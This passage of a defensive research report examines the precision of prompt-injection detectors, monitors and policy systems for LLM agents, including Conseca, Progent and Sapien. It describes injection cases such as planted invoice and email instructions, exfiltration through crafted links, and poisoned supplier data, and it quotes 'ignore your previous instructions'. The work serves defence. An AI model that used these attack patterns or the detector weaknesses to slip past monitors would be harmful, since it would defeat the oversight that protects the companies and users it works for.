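Attacks are becoming more common, but not fast enough to raise precision much soon. Google found that malicious instructions in its scans of the archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. When attacks are this rare, precision is nearly proportional to the base rate, so a 32% rise would lift a precision of 0.9% to about 1.2%.

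A company can raise precision further by choosing what to screen. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against faked voices and video, suggests checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. For the agents in the example, that might mean checking only items that lead to a payment or a changed record. If 2,000 of the 100,000 items did so, and all ten attacks were among them, the precision of a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 0.9% to 31%. But attacks with other aims, such as leaving a complaint out of a report, would go unchecked.

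### Specifications raise false alarms too

The formula applies to specification checks as well as learned detectors. For a specification check, f is the share of legitimate content or actions that the specification wrongly rejects. If that share is 1%, the check has the same precision as a learned detector with a 1% false-positive rate and the same detection rate.

The invoice contract is an example, again with invented numbers. The company receives 624 invoices a year, and one of them is fraudulent. The contract holds that invoice, along with six from honest suppliers that have changed banks, ten from suppliers that use a billing service, and three credit notes. Nineteen of the twenty alarms are false, so the precision is 5% and the false-positive rate is about 3%. That false-positive rate is worse than those of many learned detectors in published tests.

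Even so, it would probably bother the employee less. Twenty alarms a year is one every two or three weeks. The ten from the billing service have the same cause and stop once somebody adds the service's address to the suppliers' records. The check would still detect the original attack after that change, whereas raising a learned detector's threshold usually lets more attacks through. The change does, however, create a new way in for anyone who can send invoices through that service. The six changes of bank count statistically as false alarms, but a careful company would want to phone those suppliers anyway.

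Strict specifications raise more false alarms when tasks are more varied. In Agent-Sentry's comparison, CaMeL stopped 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of benign runs. If it did the same for the 2,000 daily tasks in the example, it would stop essentially all ten attacks, along with about 1,370 harmless tasks. Counting every blocked benign run as a false alarm gives a precision of 0.7%, no better than that of the item detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The true precision could be higher, because some of those benign runs may have failed for reasons other than a rejected action.

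However, specifications can also stop an attack without raising an alarm. The invoice schema discards both the attacker's grey line and a supplier's holiday greetings, without any need to tell them apart. Liu makes the same point about CaMeL, which does not depend on recognising an injection. The base rate is irrelevant to this part of a specification. Its drawback is the loss of any useful information the schema discards, which is the same whether or not a run is attacked. The formula matters again when a rule blocks a payment or holds an invoice.

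### Blocking the task or asking a person

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. If its alarms automatically block items, the company should compare the harm that blocking prevents with the work it disrupts. In the example, the detector raises about 111 false alarms for each correct one, so blocking is worthwhile only if an average attack would do more than 111 times the damage of a wrongly blocked item. Preventing a fraudulent payment of $20,000 would justify false alarms that cost up to $180 each. Blocking a web page instruction that makes the agent write gibberish would justify only false alarms that cost almost nothing.

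The detector saves less if most attacks would have failed anyway. If 3% of attacks succeed, as in the public contest, the nine correct alarms a day would prevent about 0.27 successful attacks, and the detector would break even only if each false alarm cost no more than $5.40. The 3% is only an illustration, but a company that counts every correct alarm as a prevented theft will overestimate how much its detector saves.

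Blocking also makes mistakes hard to notice. Shire and Kim point out that when a detector screens text before a model reads it, the detector's decision is final, because the model never sees the blocked text. If an assistant discards a legitimate invoice without telling anyone, the company learns of the mistake when the supplier complains.

Sending alarms to a person makes each false alarm less disruptive, since the task can continue once somebody approves it. But at two minutes each, reviewing 1,009 alarms a day to find nine attacks takes about 34 hours, or more than four full-time jobs.

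The company could spread the work by showing each alarm to the employee who started the task. With 500 employees, each would see about two alarms a day, but a real attack only about once every eleven weeks. By then the employee would have dismissed more than a hundred false alarms, and might well dismiss the real one. If employees wrongly approve half of the attacks they are shown, the company stops only 45% of attacks, even though the detector still flags 90%.

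The better choice depends on the action. *Evaluating Deception* notes that a callback before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. In the accounts assistant's case, an employee already approves every payment, so an alarm with the message "this account number is not in the supplier's record" adds a few seconds to that work and shows the employee what to check. A score of 0.87 for the whole email would be harder to act on.

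### Letting a model sort the alarms

A language model could read the thousand alarms first and close the plainly harmless ones, so that people have fewer to read. The model would then be a second detector that sees only flagged items. If it forwards 90% of the attacks and 1% of the false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, the company has about eight correct alarms and ten false ones left each day, a precision of about 45%.

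The assumption that the detector and the model make mistakes independently is doubtful. An article that quotes "ignore your previous instructions" may mislead both, so the model's false-positive rate is probably higher on flagged items than on ordinary ones. Measuring how much the model helps therefore requires testing it on flagged items.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) did this for a simulated company of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's. The detectors screened logs of logins, programs and data access, not content that an agent reads. Ordinary software combined the detectors' warning signs into alerts and gave each alert a risk score. A fixed policy sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts. Google's Gemini 4 read the rest and could close an alert only if it classified the activity as benign with at least 0.9 confidence.

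In three two-day simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks (61%) and raised 17.8 false alarms a day. In the same simulations, using Gemini 4 to sort the alerts cut false alarms by two thirds, to 5.8 a day, without losing any of the detected attacks. The calls to the model cost about $2 per simulation, so the reply is right about the cost.

The policy sent 102 of the 127 attacks to analysts regardless of the model's judgement, so only 25 depended on that judgement. In three new simulations, which Canale generated after fixing the design, analysts received alerts for 57% of the attacks, again with 5.8 false alarms a day. This time the model closed every alert for four of the 23 attacks that depended on its judgement.

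A threefold reduction would cut the item detector's false alarms in the example from 1,000 a day to about 330. Even if the model kept the alarms for all nine attacks, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 2.7%. To reach 50%, the model would have to dismiss more than 99% of the false alarms and none of the correct ones.

Canale's figures also come from two-day simulations with about 49 attacks a day. Canale warns that at a realistic attack rate, false alarms would fill the analysts' day unless related alerts were merged. If the same system faced one attack a week and raised false alarms at the same rate, it would have a 61% chance of detecting the attack and would raise about 41 false alarms that week, so its precision would be about 1.5%.

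One person can still handle a few dozen alarms a week. Sorting by a model can therefore make the volume manageable while leaving most alarms false, but Axelsson expected the share of false alarms, more than their number, to make people stop looking.

For the accounts assistant, the model would also have to read the suspicious invoice, including any text the attacker wrote to make it look harmless. The company could copy Canale's policy and decide in advance which alarms the model may not close. For example, an alarm about a new bank account would always go to the employee, even if the model classified the explanation as harmless.

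## Whether a learned detector still works on new tools and tasks

The calculations for rare attacks used fixed error rates for the detector. But developers measure those rates on particular tools and tasks, and companies keep changing both. If the accounts assistant starts handling travel claims, its traces will include calls to a booking system it has not used before. A detector that raised few false alarms on invoices may then raise many, or miss attacks it would have caught among payments.

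### Why organisations rarely used anomaly detection

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why nearly all the intrusion-detection systems that organisations ran searched for signatures of known attacks, even though researchers had worked on anomaly detection for more than twenty years. They argued that finding attacks in network traffic is a harder kind of problem than those in other fields where machine learning was doing well commercially.

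Their argument starts from the point that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble past examples. A spam filter learns from huge numbers of both spam and ordinary messages, then decides which group a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector has no examples of attacks, so it works only if its examples cover everything normal and anything else is suspect. This is called the closed-world assumption, and real networks rarely satisfy it.

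Even within one organisation, the volume of normal traffic and the mix of programs can change sharply from one hour to the next. A detector that tolerates all this variation can miss attacks, and one that doesn't will raise false alarms.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spelling checker can repair a misread letter in a scanned page. But a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Axelsson's calculation shows how few false alarms an operator can tolerate.

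Finally, an abnormal event can be harmless rather than an attack, as the assistant's first travel claim would be. Even if a detector found every unusual event, the operator would still have to work out what each one meant and whether it broke the organisation's rules.

Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for security, and that it works better in a narrow context, where the designer knows which attacks to look for and can explain why the chosen features should reveal them. Activity varies less in such a context, and alarms are easier to interpret.

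The argument applies fully to agent detectors that learn only from benign runs. It is weaker for attack classifiers, which learn from both benign and attack examples, as spam filters do. Detectors built on language models also start with a broad knowledge of text that the detectors of 2010 lacked. Companies now deploy learned detectors for agents, as Meta does with LlamaFirewall, so the old pattern of deployment is weak evidence about today's. The accounts assistant, with its one job every Friday, is close to the narrow context that Sommer and Paxson recommended, where learning works best. But a written specification is also easiest to produce in that context, so learning adds the least there.

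### A detector that read one byte

Sommer and Paxson also warned that intrusion detectors are hard to test properly. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, had already shown how misleading a test can be. They studied the network traffic in the 1999 Lincoln Labs data, on which Sekar and colleagues' system detected all 43 attacks within its scope. The attacks used published methods, but the ordinary traffic was largely simulated because real traffic would have exposed private data.

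Mahoney and Chan built a detector that should have been too simple to work. It examined one byte of each connection-request packet, recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred during training, and then raised an alarm at any other value. The best version used the third byte of the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the top systems in the original evaluation. After they mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server, it detected none of the attacks.

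The simulated training traffic contained connection requests from only 29 addresses, while the real traffic contained requests from 24,924. In the simulation, an unfamiliar address was therefore a strong sign of an attack, even on a public web server, where new visitors should be normal. The simulation also lacked the malformed but harmless packets that real networks carry.

More serious detectors also caught fewer attacks when real traffic was added to the simulated data. PHAD, which models 34 fields in packet headers, went from 76 detections to between 18 and 32, depending on which weeks of real traffic the researchers added. They also checked whether each detection made sense given how the attack worked. For PHAD, 41% did on the simulated data and 76% did on a representative mixture, so most of the detections lost were ones where PHAD had flagged a real attack for an unrelated reason.

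All the real traffic came from one server, and it probably contained a few attacks of its own. Mahoney and Chan did not test Sekar and colleagues' system, but its rate of 5.5 false alarms a day may well be higher on a real network. Mahoney and Chan did not expect the same fault in the system-call logs, which real computers had produced. Uppuluri and Sekar's test of specifications relied on system calls, so it is less open to this objection.

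### What eleven evaluations left out

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki checked for similar weaknesses in eleven works on detecting hijacked or abnormal agents from their traces, including those on TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, Trajectory Guard, Skynet and LlamaFirewall. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal runs, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies, and none of the works varied that share. Eight of the eleven tested their detectors under some change of conditions, such as new tasks or new types of anomaly, but none ran a full test on a second benchmark. Only Dang's work on Praetor tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed relevant work.

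The researchers then ran the missing tests on their own detectors, all of which score a complete trace after the run ends. Most of the training data came from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic traces covering email, banking, web, coding and medical work.

One of the detectors computes a weighted sum of two sets of features. The first set is ten numbers that describe the agent's behaviour, such as the length of the run and the number of different tools it used. The second set is how often the agent called each tool. This detector had an AUROC of 0.879, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is another name for AUC, the measure of ranking that Meta reported for Prompt Guard 2.

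The trace detector mentioned earlier has an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is only 7.6% if 2% of sessions are attacked, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training traces. On new traces, the detector flagged 77% of the attacked ones and 19% of the harmless ones. The AUROC doesn't reflect the low precision because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

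Precision also depended on which harmless traces the test contained. The detector flagged 39% of the harmless traces that AgentDrift made deliberately difficult, compared with 12% of the ordinary ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless traces were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work would probably see precision nearer the lower figure.

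### New tasks and new tools

Developers usually split their traces at random into training and test sets, so the same tasks appear in both. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much this inflates a detector's test scores. The detector, which other researchers call MCPShield, reads the traces of agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Zavrak trained it on RAS-Eval, which has 80 tasks, and compared a random split with one in which every test task was new.

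| What the detector reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| The content of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Different tasks use different tools, so a detector that learns which tools went with attacks in the tasks it has seen can't use that knowledge on a new task. Content was a more reliable signal, and a simpler learning method that read the same content reached an AUROC of 0.975 on new tasks. It detected 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless runs, which would give a precision of about 21% if 2% of runs were attacked. These figures may be too favourable because all the attacked runs came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight, and Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may partly have recognised that model's style.

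Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change in any detector's AUROC on 35 new AgentDrift tasks. The detectors had already seen every tool in these tasks, because all tasks within each of AgentDrift's five domains share one set of tools. This suggests that much of the loss in Zavrak's first row came from new tools, and that a company can worry less about new requests that use familiar tools.

To study new tools separately, they hid the names of an increasing share of tools at test time. The table compares the smallest and largest shares.

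| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False-positive rate, all familiar | False-positive rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| Behaviour and order of tools, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

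The ranking of the first three detectors reverses as more tool calls involve unfamiliar tools, and it has already begun to change when about half of them do. A company that chose the detector with the best score on familiar tools might therefore have chosen the worst one for an agent about to get many new tools.

The reversal occurred because the detector that reads the order of tools represents every unfamiliar tool by the same placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the detector never learned how it should affect the score, and it pushed harmless traces strongly towards "attack". Dropout addresses this by randomly replacing some tool names with the placeholder during training. With a fifth of the names replaced, the detector kept its performance on familiar tools and lost much less performance on unfamiliar ones.

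A threshold can also fail for reasons that dropout doesn't fix. In another experiment, the researchers left one domain out of training and then tested on it. One detector converts the full text of each step into a vector, so it needs no placeholder. It still ranked traces well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, but its threshold no longer suited the scores. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the domains. In banking it detected only 35% of attacks, although the threshold was meant to catch 80%.

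Praetor also stopped many more benign runs after Dang replaced a fifth of an agent's tools. AgentDrift's five domains share no tools, which makes the change unusually abrupt, so half is not a general limit on the share of new tools a detector can tolerate. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one area of AgentDojo at a time, the reversal between the first two detectors did not appear consistently.

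### From one benchmark to another

In the hardest test, detectors trained on AgentDrift scored recorded AgentDojo runs, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 harmless. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. The researchers also trained the same detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on new AgentDojo tasks, to check whether the detectors could learn that benchmark at all.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | After training on AgentDojo |
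|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Text of each step as a vector | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the trace | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing. The one that combined behaviour with tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones.

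The word detector, which had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, shows most clearly what went wrong. Its strongest sign of a harmless trace was the word "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training traces and 5% of the attacked ones. That difference comes from how the traces were generated and has nothing to do with hijacking. On AgentDojo, a search for five fixed attack phrases, with no learning, reached an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can therefore score well on both benchmarks by recognising how the data was made, as Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector did on the Lincoln Labs data.

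Detectors that read text before an agent acts on it also lose accuracy, though less. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on the activations of four language models, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with the usual random splits and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

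The effect on false alarms was large for some kinds of text. On a collection of business emails from Enron, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of messages when it had trained on others from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had not. An operator who relied on the first figure would get about twenty times as many false alarms as expected.

Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could usually classify a text correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. Another probe identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time from the same activations. But dataset recognition can't fully explain the drop in accuracy on unseen datasets. Five datasets contained a reasonable mixture of attacks and harmless text, and accuracy on those still fell by an average of 12.5 points when the probe had not trained on them.

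The results also depended on the model in ways that would be hard to predict. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions planted in tool results, but with the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B it detected none. Many of Fomin's other examples are prompts that a user types, so the averages are only a rough guide to how well the probes work on content that an agent reads. Still, most of the probes kept much of their ability, so the drop to chance in Abbasi and colleagues' test looks like an unusually bad case.

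### A judge trained on neither benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues gave the same traces to AlignmentCheck, the model judge in LlamaFirewall. In this test the judge received the request and the tool calls but not the tool outputs, which contained the planted instructions. Nobody had trained it on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5, both far above the scores of all the detectors trained on AgentDrift.

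An operator has to act on the judge's decisions, however, and those still included many false alarms.

| Benchmark | Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

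A precision of 32% is good enough for some purposes. In 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, an analyst would receive about 55 alarms, 18 of them real. The precision estimate is rough because it is based on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless runs, and the researchers' interval runs from 20% to 59%. Some of those false alarms were cases where the model refused to answer, which the software counts as alarms. If only 0.5% of sessions were attacked, as in the earlier example of 2,000 daily tasks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%.

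On AgentDrift, the commercial model flagged nearly a third of the harmless traces and did worse than the open one. The judge's ability to rank traces carried over between benchmarks much better than its false alarm rate. Testing Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo alone would not have revealed this.

Because the judge looks at actions, an analyst using it also spends less time on instructions that the agent ignored. Of the 4,987 attacks in AgentDojo's records that the agent resisted, the judge flagged 21% with Llama and 6% with Claude. The word detector flagged 31%, even after training on AgentDojo.

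It is also weak on new tools because it depends on what their names mean. When the researchers hid every tool name in AgentDrift, the AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. The judge can infer a good deal about a new tool from a name like `update_supplier_record`, but almost nothing from one like `service_14`.

These figures may overstate the judge's performance. Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. A Llama 3.3 model generated AgentDrift's traces, which could make them easier for a judge built on the same model. However, Claude ran at its lowest thinking setting, and more reasoning might have reduced its errors.

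The study of trained detectors used simple detectors and its own version of one published design, so it did not show that Skynet or Trajectory Guard would drop to chance. It tested transfer in one direction between one pair of benchmarks. The two differ in their tools, their attacks and what counts as a hijacked run, and the study can't show which difference caused the failure. GPT-4o alone produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. Attackers can also influence some of the features a detector uses, so any of these detectors may do worse against someone who adapts to it.

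### Broader training and better judges

These detectors may have failed because their training was too narrow. If so, developers could train on many more tools and tasks, or use a general-purpose model already trained on almost every kind of text.

Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors that screen tool outputs gives this reply some support. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on material in the form that agents read, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign results, the detector caught 82% of the attacks planted in AgentDojo and all of those planted in τ-bench. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) also reports that a guard model for web agents works on kinds of site outside its training data. However, two of its three test sets for this contain only attacks, so they don't measure how often the guard raises false alarms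 on unfamiliar sites.

Liu's other results suggest that a detector's training data must resemble what it will screen, and that breadth alone is not enough. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code. With the threshold again set to flag 1% of benign items, it caught 95% of BIPIA's attacks and 2% of AgentDojo's. Its training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside τ-bench's tool results, PIGuard detected 52% of those it had trained on and 56% of the rest. Even the Horizon-Labs detector caught only 38% of BIPIA's attacks.

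Fomin's probes had fairly broad training too, since each was trained on every dataset but one. Fomin also tried seven standard ways to make a model depend less on where its data came from, such as giving small datasets more weight. The best raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, and the worst lowered it by 1.75. Broader training probably helps when it includes something like the company's new tool, but the company can't tell in advance whether it does.

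The case for general-purpose judges is stronger, because Abbasi and colleagues' judge kept its ranking ability where every trained detector lost it. But judges also miss attacks. Liu tested two small ones, with seven and eight billion parameters, which read the user's request and one tool result. With the threshold set as before, they caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks and only 8% to 15% on BIPIA. Liu attributes part of this to the prompt's question, which covers some of the attacker's possible goals better than others.

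The wording of that prompt can matter as much as the model. Fomin tried four versions with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The most cautious version caught 11% of the planted instructions and flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts. A version that told the model to act as a security analyst caught 93% but flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts, including 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. Larger models may well be less sensitive to wording, but a stronger model can still behave very differently on new material. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a false alarm rate of 3.8% on one benchmark and 31.3% on the other.

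So a good judge makes unfamiliar runs much easier to rank, but a company still has to measure false alarms on its own agents. It can do this fairly easily by running the detector for a few weeks without blocking anything and counting the alarms, nearly all of which will be false if attacks are rare. Liu found that detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to have many on τ-bench, so published tests on tool results can at least help rule out the worst detectors.

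The detection rate is harder to measure, because ordinary traffic contains too few attacks. Liu's rankings by detection rate agreed only weakly between the two agent benchmarks. A company would have to plant test instructions in copies of its own tools' results and count how many the detector caught. For the accounts assistant, with its three tools, both measurements are manageable. Once the assistant starts handling travel claims, the company would have to repeat them with the booking system included, because it could infer little about the new work from the old error rates.

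## Whether a specification can be written for open-ended tasks

If the accounts assistant starts handling travel claims, the invoice contract won't cover them, so someone will have to write a new one. Ko and colleagues could specify Unix programs because each had a limited job, and the invoice contract works for the same reason. But people also give agents work whose steps they can't list in advance, and such work may not have limits that anyone can write down.

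### Four tasks, from closed to open

Suppose the company wants agents for four jobs: paying invoices, sorting email, researching packaging suppliers on the web, and fixing failing tests in its software repository. The table gives roughly the tightest contract that would still let each agent do its job. These contracts are untested illustrations.

| Task | Contract | Legitimate content or actions it rejects | Harmful content it accepts |
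|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | Draft payments only to the account on record, up to what remains on the purchase order | Credit notes, invoices from a new billing service | An invoice for goods that never arrived |
| Sorting email | Read one email at a time and give it one of eight labels; no sending, deleting or opening links | Emails that need two labels or a new one | A phishing email worded to earn the label "urgent" |
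| Researching suppliers | Search the web and open only addresses copied exactly from earlier results; no forms, logins or messages; give a source for every claim | Prices that a supplier gives only to people who fill in a form | A false price or certificate on a supplier's website |
| Fixing a repository | Edit files on a separate branch and run tests without network access; a person reviews the result | Fixes that need a new library or online documentation | A bug report recommending a fix that removes a security check |

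The email contract is nearly as tight as the invoice contract, even though anyone can write anything in an email, because the model can only return a label and must read each email separately. If it read the whole inbox at once, a sentence in one email could change the labels of the others. When it reads them separately, attackers can influence only the labels of their own messages.

The research contract restricts addresses because an agent can leak data just by opening a page. For example, a planted instruction might tell it to add the company's customer list to the end of a link. An agent that can only open addresses it has copied exactly can't build such a link, although its search queries can still leak some data. The contract doesn't define a good supplier, so the agent may read any number of pages and draw any conclusion from them.

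The repository contract mostly limits where the agent works. Running the tests means running whatever code the repository contains, including code the agent just wrote, so permission to run tests is permission to do almost anything the test environment allows. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, had a similar problem when testing a policy system on long tasks in real applications. They switched off a tool that runs arbitrary Python code because it would have given the agents almost unlimited abilities. A handful of tasks would otherwise have used the tool.

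Ko and colleagues' premise therefore holds well for invoices and email. For supplier research, the company can list the permitted actions but not the steps of good research. For the repository, the company can define the workspace but can't say much about which changes there are legitimate.

### False claims in valid fields

All four contracts limit what the agent does, but none can verify what it reads. Suppose a supplier's website falsely says its boxes cost €0.42 each and are certified compostable. If the agent copies both claims into its report and cites the website, the report passes every check. A stricter format wouldn't help, because false claims can fit it as well as true ones.

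Checking a claim requires information that the attacker doesn't control. A company can check an invoice against its purchase orders and delivery records, and it can ask the body that issued a certificate to confirm it. But a price may have no independent record until somebody asks for a quote. Requiring two sources for every claim helps only if different people wrote them.

A contract can still limit the damage. If the research agent can't place orders, a false price leads at worst to a bad recommendation, and the employee can look up the source before buying anything.

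In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among valid options. They left the two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent to a different hotel out of their tests. They argue that anyone who controls the source can change the information, and that a person couldn't tell the difference either. This is a good reason not to expect a policy on tool calls to stop such attacks. But leaving them out means that the results don't cover what may be the main risk for an agent that researches suppliers.

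False data can cause wrong actions as well as wrong reports. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on AgentDojo that corrupt the data an agent relies on. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 22.2% with Progent and 23.1% with CaMeL.

### Conseca: a policy for each request

A general assistant can't use one fixed policy for every task. If the policy permits sending email, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the assistant send one when it was only asked to summarise the inbox. If the policy forbids sending email, the assistant can't reply to anyone. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose writing a new policy for every request. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write the policies because no company could employ enough experts to do it.

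The policy model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, and context the developer trusts, which in the prototype included the date, email addresses and file names. For each tool, the model writes a rule that specifies whether the agent may use the tool, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. The model is never given the text of an email, so an attacker's email can't change the rules. Ordinary software checks every action against these rules. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so the agent can try something else.

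In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email and allows the agent to send it only from Alice, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The recipient rule would stop the agent from following an instruction to forward messages to an outside address. But the subject-line rule would also block a reply headed "Re: server down", even if the problem was urgent. Because the model could not read the messages, it had to guess what Alice's replies would look like.

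Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now old. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out any actions requested in urgent emails. The researchers tested only this one attack and call their results preliminary.

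Conseca's developers also compare it with anomaly detection. A Conseca policy is a model of good behaviour too, but it comes from a language model's general knowledge rather than records of past activity. It can therefore cover a request that nobody has made before, for which an anomaly detector would have no examples. The developers suggest that anomaly detection may work better on events such as system calls, which are more predictable and contain no natural language.

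Conseca's main limit is that its policy model receives so little context. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The policy has to depend on the email, but the policy model can't read it.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Progent handles such requests by letting the policy change as the agent learns more. The policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages to only one person. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

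In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes the first policy from this request, allowing only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account. The model therefore proposes adding three tools that read email, look up the Slack account and post a message. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes limiting messages to that account.

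Progent treats these two changes differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so every call that the new policy allows was already allowed. Any other change is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be met, decides which it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically but needs approval for expansions. In the example, the Slack limit takes effect immediately, while the three new tools have to wait.

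Suppose one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the policy model to propose permission to send email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but their proof doesn't cover whether the approver decides well.

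On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. But in this test, the system approved every expansion automatically, so the guarantee contributed nothing. The result shows instead that the attacks rarely succeeded against the policy model. Without updates, the first policy lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would reject any malicious address.

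Progent did less well in other tests. *SecureClaw* reports that 3.8% of attacks succeeded when its developers ran Progent on AgentDojo, and that the agent completed 59 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. On Agent-Sentry's own benchmark, Sequeira and colleagues found that Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs. They attribute the loss to Progent's lists of permitted values. If a person called Lily is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's choice in another, including her on the list lets the attack through, and leaving her out blocks the legitimate tasks.

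Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which would be a light burden for a user. However, the agent has to change its plan in response to what it finds in only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). An agent researching suppliers would probably ask for approval much more often. If a supplier's page says to email the sales office for a price list, the agent needs permission to send that email. The approver would see an unfamiliar address and a plausible reason whether the page belonged to a real supplier or an attacker.

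### Sapien: rules from a page the user names

The two people who wrote Conseca also worked on Sapien, the policy system by Tiffany and colleagues. Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls, and the rules for later calls can use the results of earlier ones. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then make one payment, which must go to Acme and match an amount in the list. A policy that checks each call separately can't express this limit on the payment, because the amount is unknown when the task begins.

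Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list" with a web address, don't specify even what kinds of action the agent should take. Sapien's first policy for this request allows the agent only to fetch that page and leaves the remaining rules to be filled in later. After the agent fetches the page, the policy model reads it and writes rules for the tasks it lists. If the tasks are to forward an invoice to accounting and send Alice a summary, the new rules permit those two messages and no others.

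The policy model therefore reads outside text in the middle of the task, which Conseca was designed to prevent. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user chose to delegate to this page, so its contents count as if the user had typed them. Anyone who can edit the list can add a malicious task to it without prompt injection.

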